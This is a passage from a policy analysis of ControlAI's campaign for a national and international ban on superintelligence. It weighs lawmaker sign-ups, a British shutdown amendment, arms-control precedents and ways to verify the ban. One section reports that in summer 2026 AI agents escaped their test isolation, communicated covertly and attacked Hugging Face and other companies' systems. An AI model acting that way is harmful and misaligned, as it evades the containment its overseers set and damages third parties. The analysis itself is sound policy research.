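| Spring 2026 | 21 public declarations in Britain; 89 lawmakers briefed in Canada; 18 members of Congress briefed | Miotti and colleagues |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 British supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures | lgonza and co-author |

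Miotti reports that in roughly the first two months of 2026, the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100, with one staff member in each country. This fast growth shows that the method doesn't depend on British contacts. It is unclear how much the British names helped, because the staff had also had a year to improve their pitch, and ControlAI has not run the same campaign in a comparable country without citing those names.

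The 21 declarations are more informative than the larger numbers. Even if each came from a different person, fewer than one in five of the British supporters later spoke or wrote about the danger in a way that met ControlAI's own test.

### How the British campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians beside eight other British campaigns, including drives for climate laws and for a referendum on membership of the European Union. For each one they collected the number of lawmakers who signed up, the time it took, the size of the staff and how much the campaign asked of its supporters. They conclude that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

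The comparison is not independent. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, the two organizations collaborate, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, and their table contains enough detail for readers to check the conclusion.

ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and which the paper describes as the closest match, gained about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI's total also includes members of the devolved legislatures and the unelected House of Lords. Only about half of its 93 Westminster supporters sit in the Commons, so it gained roughly 35 members of the Commons a year, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge.

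ControlAI also may not have gained more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour. With about three people working on the British parliament, ControlAI gained around 31 supporters per staff member per year. Zero Hour had one or two such staff for five and a half years, which works out to between 22 and 45 supporters per staff member per year, although it also had many volunteers.

ControlAI had a harder task than the climate campaigns because its subject was almost unknown. When it began, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, whereas the climate campaigns approached legislators who were already partly receptive. But novelty may also have helped ControlAI, since parties had no settled line on superintelligence and lawmakers could sign without opposing anyone. Its success rate of about 48.5% also counts only politicians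 who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more receptive than those who ignored the email.

Two of the groups compared with ControlAI eventually got what they wanted. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign for a climate law in May 2005, gathered the signatures of 412 members of the Commons, and saw the Climate Change Act pass in November 2008. The People's Pledge contributed to the referendum, which the authors call a much bigger success than anything ControlAI has achieved. A third group, the Conservative Environment Network, fell from more than 130 members of parliament at its peak to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's support is spread across parties, which should protect it from a similar collapse, but some of its supporters will still lose their seats.

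The British campaign has also reached few of the people who would negotiate a treaty. According to official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI. lgonza and the co-author found about one for ControlAI, and none at the technology department, though ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office. They note that the two counts aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of parliament. But Miotti himself says that the executive has to want the ban.

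### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

ControlAI's figures mostly count lawmakers who have signed a statement. Signing is a very different commitment from a lawmaker voting for a measure against the party's wishes, a parliament enacting a law, or a government asking other states for a treaty.

The British statement is also milder than the campaign around it. Signatories note that scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction to be a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They do not ask for a ban or a treaty, so a member of parliament who hopes that a well-regulated British company builds superintelligence first could still sign.

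Canadian supporters went further in 2026, when a group of members of parliament and senators declared that Canada should negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists sixteen of them, from the Liberals, the Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois and the Senate, plus one independent. Martin Champoux, one of the sixteen, signed for all the Bloc's members of parliament. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, endorsed the statement.

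This comes closer than anything else in ControlAI's record to demanding a change in foreign policy, and the signatories word it in the terms the plans require. But only the cabinet can open negotiations. The tracker marks the recommendation "Untracked" and lists no response from the Canadian government.

### The shutdown amendment

Britain is a better test of how much the signatures matter, because supporters there tried to change the law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Computer Weekly and others called it an AI "kill switch".

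An amendment that appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. They would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have gone to the High Court. Ministers would also have had to publish a report every six months on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of "superintelligent AI". lgonza and a co-author describe the amendment as the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security.

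The amendment fell far short of a ban on superintelligence. Its emergency power applied only if an AI system was already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the providers of essential services. It would not have covered a company privately training a far more dangerous model that had no customers yet. The amendment dealt with a failure after release, while the plans call for stopping development before then.

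In the debate on 16 June 2026, Sobel did not press the amendment to a vote but asked the minister, Kanishka Narayan, to consider adding it to the bill (Hansard, 2026). Narayan recognised his concerns but said the bill already allowed the government to give orders to the organisations it covered when a compromised system threatened national security. Such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Narayan agreed to a meeting, and the Commons passed the bill without the amendment.

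The Commons voted on three amendments that day, which Valerie Vaz MP lists, and rejected them all, the closest by 246 votes to 162. Sobel's amendment would probably have lost too. Not putting it to a vote was a reasonable choice because it kept the minister's goodwill. But it also means that no British lawmaker has had to vote for or against the amendment, and nobody knows how many of the 125 would have defied their party to support it.

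### After the incidents of summer 2026

The bill then went to the House of Lords, and meanwhile the danger became easier to picture. In July, around 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says they exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

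British legislators responded quickly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency shutdown powers in the Lords. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give statutory powers to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and Mondaq links these amendments directly to the Hugging Face attack. Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill, supported by ControlAI, that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI" in Britain, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. A bill from an ordinary member seldom becomes law unless the government makes time for it, but this one does contain the measure that the plans call for.

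The government's position also shifted, though in a different direction. In June the minister had thought the powers already in the bill were enough. But on 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause from about the same time that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

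The timing suggests that the incidents contributed, although peers were also pressing for changes and companies were warning of more AI-driven attacks. This is probably the best evidence so far that events can change an official position on AI, but the change was towards supervision. A government that inspects and tests AI systems expects to find the dangerous ones and deal with them, which assumes that somebody can control them. MIRI's argument depends on the government concluding that nobody can.

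### Accepting the danger and building anyway

Miotti and colleagues treat the failure to stop superintelligence mostly as a mistake that information can correct. One commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* disagrees with the plan for this reason, and sees a conflict of interests instead. The behavior of the AI companies lends this objection some support. Their heads signed the statement on extinction, and Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Miotti and colleagues cite these warnings to show lawmakers that the danger is real. But Altman and his rivals kept developing AI, so at least in their case, knowing about the danger was not enough to make them stop.

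A government could reason in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a very frightened government cares only about survival and thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 50% if a rival built it and 30% if its own, more careful developers did. It faces the 50% risk if it stops and the rival continues, and the 30% risk if it races and wins, so stopping is safer only if there is more than a 40% chance that the rival will stop as well.

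Making this government more afraid does not necessarily help. If a briefing raised the government's estimates to 75% and 45%, the government would still need a 40% chance that the rival would stop. That required chance falls only when the two estimates move closer together, and it reaches zero when the government thinks its own developers are as likely to lose control as anyone else's. Advocates therefore have to show that nobody can control superintelligence, which is harder to prove than that it is dangerous.

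Expert opinion supports the claim that superintelligence is dangerous much better than the claim that nobody can control it. MIRI thinks disaster is almost certain whoever builds the system, but even Roussel and colleagues, who favour a pause, put the risk of catastrophe at only 15%. An official who wants to believe that a national champion can keep control can find qualified people who agree. Others doubt that the warnings are sincere. TechRadar attributes the calls for a kill switch partly to "fear-based marketing" by Altman that backfired. Such doubts are a problem for a campaign that quotes company heads as witnesses to the danger.

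Fear of AI can even become a reason to build more of it at home. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed shutdown powers but told ITPro that the best way to remove "existential security risks" was to stop relying on foreign technology companies. He has a commercial interest, but the idea has support in Parliament. One of the amendments the Commons rejected in June, which won 77 votes, would have required a digital sovereignty strategy, including support for domestic technology.

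ControlAI has had its best results in Britain and Canada, whose governments can accept the danger without facing the hardest form of the choice between racing and stopping. A government that does face that choice also needs a reason to think its rival would stop too, which a briefing on the risk of extinction doesn't provide.

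## Setting an example by passing a national ban

A government that fears superintelligence has to guess whether its rivals would stop too, and advocates hope that a ban in one country will make others more willing to stop. ControlAI's explanation of how it designed the Direct Institutional Plan lists a lawmaker's support, a country's decision to legislate and an individual's public stance in the same sentence, as if they all helped in the same way, but a law could influence other governments in ways that a signature can't. ControlAI gives no figure for how much each national commitment helps, and the effect of a ban can't be measured yet because no country has passed one.

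### What a law adds to a warning

Other governments know that a minister can call superintelligence a threat to humanity and still welcome new AI laboratories. A ban is more convincing if it requires the country to give something up, because a government that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to do so.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign ministry sees a 20% chance that another government is seriously worried, and that a worried government would pass a ban 60% of the time. If the ban costs almost nothing, an unworried government might also pass it 30% of the time to please its voters, and the ministry should raise its estimate only to 33% after the ban passes. If the ban closes a valuable industry and an unworried government would pass it only 3% of the time, the estimate should rise to 83%.

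Even a national ban that requires little sacrifice gives other parliaments a text to copy. The first country to draft one has to decide how to define superintelligence and who inspects the data centres, and later countries can start from those decisions. Later bans should also be easier to defend at home, because a minister proposing the fifth can point to four countries that have already lived under one.

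The closest evidence comes from arms control, where states have several times halted an activity first and asked their rivals to follow. Bidgood and Revill (2026) examine three such cases in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They caution that three cases, all American or Soviet, are too few to generalise from.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

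On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its work on them to defence. He said he hoped other nations would follow. He also supported a British draft treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, an approach the Soviet Union opposed.

Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. The Soviet Union took longer to change its position. American diplomats saw signs of a shift in August 1970, and on 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. The two superpowers presented identical texts in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The United States had meanwhile begun to destroy its stocks, and it later invited the Soviet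 health minister to visit a converted facility.

A rival had changed its position within 16 months, and a treaty now banned a whole class of weapons. But the treaty did little to stop anyone who intended to cheat. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, notes that the superpowers had removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification.

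The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its secret programme, which became the largest in the world and ran until at least 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about it and banned it by decree. The Federation of American Scientists says the stockpile included at least twenty tons of weapons-grade smallpox. In terms of the joining condition, the Soviet Union became a party without giving up G, because nobody could check whether it was complying.

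Soviet leaders may never have believed that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that in the late 1960s the American government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme continued. The director of a Russian research institute later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would have distrusted American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them.

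The United States had also given up little that it valued. Field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, but Nixon's scientific advisers considered them slow, unreliable and difficult to store. The National Security Council judged the weapons' value for retaliation "not great". The country still had a large nuclear arsenal and kept its chemical weapons.

The United States even had a selfish reason to want other countries to follow when Nixon renounced biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, American planners probably feared that poorer countries would acquire these weapons as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. On this account, Nixon's announcement was partly meant to mislead those countries into thinking biological weapons were not worth the effort. An American government that banned frontier AI would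 be in a very different position, because it would be giving up something it believes to be extremely useful.

### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and appealed to the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had just completed its most extensive series of tests, so it gave up little at first by stopping. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called the timing peculiar. He also objected that the Soviet Union had reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with its already announced tests.

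*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the announcement nevertheless put Washington under great political pressure. Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study how to monitor a ban, and they met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

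On 22 August, the day after the experts finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October, even though the Soviet Union had already announced a halt. The joint moratorium then lasted nearly three years without a treaty.

By then both sides were giving up tests they valued. The Pentagon pressed constantly for new ones, and Khrushchev faced similar pressure from his own military. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in three months, among them the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union and atmospheric tests the following April. Together, the two countries tested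 more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The moratorium was only part of the reason, since it had collapsed two years earlier. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides since then. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised in a conciliatory speech that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev praised the speech.

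The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which eased most of the public's fear of radioactive fallout. It allowed underground tests, which the superpowers routinely used to keep improving their weapons. China and France, whose nuclear programmes were less advanced, did not sign and went on to test in the atmosphere for years. Khrushchev may have hoped that the treaty would isolate China, but China became more hostile and continued its nuclear programme.

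### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–1987

The events of 1961 made the next Soviet offer harder to believe. On 28 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. He announced this the next day.

Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many of Reagan's officials were determined not to be fooled a second time. They took the quick publicity as a sign that Gorbachev did not expect agreement. Reagan also told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests, while the United States still had to catch up. His government was building new nuclear weapons and developing missile defences.

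Reagan responded by inviting Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. In December Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt, and Time reported that the administration "suddenly" began to listen. But that month Reagan decided that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack.

According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*, Gorbachev said in March 1986 that the Soviet halt to nuclear testing would last until the next American test. But he extended it in May and again in August, although American testing continued. The Soviet Union kept to the moratorium for about 19 months, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests. It ended the moratorium after another American test in February 1987.

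The Soviet Union probably sacrificed little in August 1985, but it sacrificed more as the moratorium went on. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that by December 1986 Moscow was claiming "serious sacrifices" to its security. Moscow had an obvious interest in saying so, but FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, had seen some sign that the sacrifice was real. Its analysts observed that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the August 1986 extension to his own public and might face pressure to resume testing, though they thought he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in the West.

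The moratorium had some slower effects. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. The two countries carried out a joint verification experiment in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of nuclear explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed to these talks by putting nuclear testing back on the agenda. These results had some value, but a country that stopped AI development for 19 months while its rival continued might fall behind permanently.

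### Why the rival followed in 1991

The response was much faster in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, withdraw others from ships and take its bombers off alert, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts and began another one-year halt to nuclear testing. That halt prompted members of both American parties to propose a law stopping American tests. The law took effect in October 1992.

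Gorbachev had tried almost the same thing twice, and the United States followed only the second time. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, and Bush and Gorbachev already trusted each other. Both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals and wanted to save money. Some of Bush's cuts were also easy, because the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships and Bush's national security adviser thought one of the cancelled missiles was "a terrible program".

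From these cases, Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps may work better once weapons development has levelled off. They also advise a state to act when its rival is at a similar stage of modernisation. AI is still improving quickly, so an American or Chinese ban today would face conditions closer to those of 1985 than 1991. A rival that was behind could suspect the leading state of trying to preserve its advantage, as Reagan suspected Gorbachev of doing.

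### Copying and reacting to the same event

When several countries pass similar laws, the later ones may have copied the earlier ones, or all of them may have reacted to the same event. Researchers who study policy diffusion, the process by which one government's choice changes another's, try to tell these explanations apart.

In *The Globalization of Liberalization*, Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins (2004) studied how governments opened or restricted trade payments, capital flows and exchange rates. They examined whether a government's changes tracked those of particular other countries, after accounting for domestic conditions. They distinguished two ways other countries' choices could influence a government: by altering the benefits of a policy and by providing information about whether it works. They found that governments responded to the policies of their economic competitors and of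 culturally similar countries.

The finding about competitors suggests that commercial pressure would discourage countries from copying a ban on advanced AI. A country whose competitors open up to foreign capital risks losing investment unless it opens up too. But if its competitors ban advanced AI, it can gain researchers and customers by leaving its own industry alone.

The finding about similar countries is more encouraging for part of ControlAI's plan. It gives some reason to expect that a British ban would influence Canada or Australia, though there is much less reason to expect it to influence China. Evidence about economic policy also may not apply to a technology that governments consider vital to their security.

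After a serious AI accident, it would be especially hard to tell whether one country's ban had led another to follow. If Britain banned superintelligence a month after the accident and Canada did so two months later, campaigners could credit Britain's example even if the accident had persuaded both governments. Copying would be a more likely explanation if Canadian ministers cited the British law, reused its wording, or acted when nothing else had changed. The difference matters for ControlAI's plan because a country that reacted only to the accident would have passed its ban without Britain's example.

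### What the spread of AI laws shows

AI regulation has spread quickly, but it is uncertain how much of this comes from countries copying each other. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security institute, cites laws in South Korea and Brazil, European obligations for the most capable models and Chinese frameworks for extreme risks. It describes these measures as "emerging independently", which suggests that governments have reacted to the same dangers rather than to each other. The article argues for international cooperation and doesn't test whether the measures were independent. Some of its examples come from a research laboratory in Shanghai and an AI company in Abu Dhabi rather than from governments.

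The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example that other states might follow. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to GCSP, South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, and a Chinese framework has a tier near the same figure. A draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. If these governments took the idea from Europe, they weakened it by raising the threshold about tenfold. But they could equally have taken the number from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used 10²⁶ FLOP before the European law was in force.

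The US federal government has resisted the European approach more openly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The order rejects any requirement for a licence or advance approval. Europe's example has not led Washington to impose similar legal duties, although both now favour some testing of advanced models.

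American states provide clearer evidence of copying. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, on the safety of the most advanced models, in June 2025. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 53, that September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. She said the act built on California's framework.

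New York had decided to legislate before California's law existed, but California influenced what New York's final law said. The two laws still differ, though: New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The example supports the idea that a first law gives others a text to work from, but it doesn't show that California's law made New York's more likely to pass.

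All of these laws let AI development continue. They require companies to test models, publish safety plans or report incidents. Several of them apply at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times the ceiling above which MIRI's draft would prohibit training altogether. Because a ban would require companies to stop, the spread of these laws is weak evidence of whether bans would spread.

### What a first ban could achieve

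States with little to give up are the most likely to follow a ban, as Canada and Sweden did after Nixon's announcement. The same thing happened after the United States promised in 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Several American allies, including Japan, France, Germany and Britain, made the same promise that year, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on such tests. The commitment was also endorsed by 54 companies in 17 countries. Russia and China responded negatively and have not matched it.

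A ban in a middle power could produce a similar pattern. Canada would give up little by passing one, so its ban would be weak evidence of how much a worried government would sacrifice. A strict British ban would be stronger evidence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though the company could move its most advanced work to the United States.

Middle powers do have one advantage in proposing arms control. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao argues that Russia and China are more likely to oppose a sensible proposal if it comes from the United States than from a third party, and he recommends that states outside the rival blocs lead. By this reasoning, Brazil might be a better country to go first than Britain or Canada, which are American allies, if the aim is to persuade China. ControlAI's preference for the G7 makes sense if the goal is to work in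 democracies it can influence, but it doesn't fit Zhao's advice well.

Bidgood and Revill also recommend that a state tell its rivals privately before it announces a unilateral step, and that the step involve a sacrifice and be hard to reverse. ControlAI's campaign is public by design, but a parliament usually debates a bill for months, so rival states would get more notice than Gorbachev gave Reagan. A ban on AI development would be easier to reverse than the United States' destruction of its biological weapons, because a parliament can repeal the law and the researchers and chips may still be there. A country that dismantled its largest AI clusters would send a stronger signal, but it would give up much more.

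In both Soviet moratoria, discussion progressed when it turned to inspection. Eisenhower dismissed the 1958 announcement, but the day after experts reported that they could detect most violations, he offered to stop testing. Reagan's government paid more attention once Gorbachev offered to admit inspectors. A country would therefore be more likely to get a rival to follow its ban if it also let that rival check that it had stopped.

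## Showing that a ban can be enforced at a bearable cost

A government considering a ban like another country's will want to know whether inspectors can catch developers who break it, and how much useful AI its own economy would lose. A working example could be more convincing evidence on both points than argument. If one country licensed its AI developers, limited their compute and inspected their data centres for a few years while its hospitals and banks kept the AI they needed, other governments would have less reason to think a ban would be ineffective or do too much economic harm.

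In the joining condition, a good demonstration lowers C, the cost of complying, and raises R, the reduction in risk. Lowering C would seldom be enough by itself. In the earlier invented examples, C was only 1 for both the chip-importing country and the leading state, and both would have stayed out even if C had been zero. A demonstration therefore has to work mainly by raising R, by convincing a government that its rivals could not cheat.

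### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for use in any country, puts the licensing idea from A Narrow Path into a form that a parliament could adopt. It would turn national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three licences:

- **Training:** Developers need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and must explain how they would reduce the risks and shut the system down.
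- **Compute:** Data centres and cloud providers need one above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and must track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- **Application:** Anyone who builds on a licensed model needs one, but approval is automatic unless the changes make the model significantly more capable.

The first two thresholds work fairly well together. About 100 H100s perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could therefore leave small sites alone and still catch large runs, unless a developer spread one run over many sites. Thirty sites just under the limit could together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than six weeks.

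The application licence is meant to protect the economy, since most businesses use models that somebody else trained. ControlAI says the scheme would let countries keep the benefits of "practical AI". But the same brief still requires proof of safety in advance, which nobody has yet provided for a general-purpose model. A regulator would have to apply this rule leniently to allow the models that businesses rely on, and that would show that the economy can cope but not that the ban works.

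In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a reader argued that its rule against AIs improving other AIs would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only found systems, which it called "a very small subset of all AI activities". A commenter pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI today would count as found systems. But the rule would only stop people from using ChatGPT to improve similar models, so most users would hardly notice it. AI companies would be affected much more, and they would tell foreign governments about the cost.

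### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path in Appendix C of their report in which the United States and China demonstrate the system to each other before other countries join. The last column of the table is an interpretation and does not come from the appendix.

| Stage | What happens | What governments could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The two leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification. | Whether the two are willing to talk |
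| 2. Transparency | They exchange confidential yearly reports on major systems, covering hardware and data-centre locations but not weights or algorithms. They give notice of large training runs, and other countries begin voluntary disclosures. | Whether the reports match what each side's intelligence services see |
| 3. Limits and tests | They negotiate a ban on large training runs and test ways to check how chips are used. | Whether inspectors can recognise forbidden training |
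| 4. Agreement | The prohibitions take effect. | Whether developers obey, and what the halt costs |
| 5. Research | Countries work on controlling superintelligence and on problems such as unemployment and misuse. | Whether the halt can last |
| 6. Superintelligence | The world builds it with the solutions from stage 5. | The halt is over |

The third stage is the most useful demonstration. The two countries would test their inspection methods before either had stopped, so neither would fall behind if a test failed. Other states could then adopt methods already tried by two rivals that distrust each other.

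Nobody would learn the halt's economic cost until the fourth stage, after both countries had committed themselves. Under ControlAI's sequence, countries could learn this sooner, because at least one would have lived under the limits before the treaty.

### What the European Union has shown so far

The closest thing to a test is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the Act does not require a licence for training or cap the size of training runs, so it provides only indirect evidence about a halt.

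A halt depends first on finding large training runs, and the EU mostly relies on developers to report them. The AI Office uses training compute as a marker, much as the halt plans would, and its guidelines treat a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that developers must notify the office when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk.

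The office also has an anonymous inbox for employees and contractors, and a complaints channel for companies that build on another firm's model, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies and could interview their employees during investigations.

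The AI Office used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent binding requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also sent developers requests about safety and security. The missing summaries were easy to notice because the duty to publish them applies to models on the European market. Under a halt, however, inspectors would have to find a training run while the model was still inside the developer's data centre.

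There is a little more evidence on whether companies obey. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It is mildly encouraging that companies outside Europe answered.

However, the companies asked about training data had also stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office, and the duty to publish summaries was already a year old. Some may have been relying on the grace period for older models. But if others ignored an easy obligation until somebody could fine them, they would probably put up much more resistance to an order to stop training.

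The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told companies it was high time they got their most advanced models under control, after several had escaped their test environments. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' reports. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. An order to withdraw a leading model would test obedience much better than a request for documents, though the developer could still train the model's successor elsewhere.

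Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. The ban will give some evidence of how well regulators can enforce rules against many small developers. But regulators can look for these products in app stores, where a secret training run would not appear.

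The EU has provided almost no evidence that a country could ban superintelligence and still keep most of AI's benefits. Its rules for general-purpose models mainly require documents, tests and safeguards, so they can show at most that businesses can tolerate those requirements. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. A foreign government could take the delay as a sign that even these rules, which are milder than a ban, were too burdensome.

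### What a rival would need to see for itself

Even a very successful national regulator would not reassure a rival government. If a British regulator certified that every company in the country had stayed within the limits, Chinese officials would still have to trust the regulator and believe that the British government had not exempted a secret project of its own. Such exemptions are normal. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

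Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their Appendix D separates a country's search for chips on its own territory from other countries' checks. At home, police can pose as buyers of illegal chips, but doing so abroad would cause a diplomatic row. Foreign inspectors would rely more on satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers. They might even visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough electricity to disguise a large data centre.

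Sales records could also expose a secret government project, since even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, so the records would have large gaps.

The timetable in Appendix D depends on how quickly a group of chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors must be monitoring the largest clusters on the first day, because 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in less than three hours. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days, so they must be monitoring it by day 10. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days, and its deadline is day 100. The smallest covered clusters are slower still, so inspectors have two years to find them.

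Nobody could meet those deadlines without preparation. The appendix assumes that national authorities know about every cluster above 1,000 H100s before the treaty takes effect. A country that licenses compute would have a list of these clusters, trained inspectors, and data centre operators used to their visits. This would make foreign inspection much faster, even though a rival would not accept the country's own findings.

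### An independent regulator in China

*Local detours on a narrow path* gives several reasons why the kind of regulator ControlAI proposes might fail in China. National regulators can be pressured by the Party, local governments and companies, and they enforce the existing AI rules unevenly. Local officials gain from economic growth and might protect a successful AI company. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

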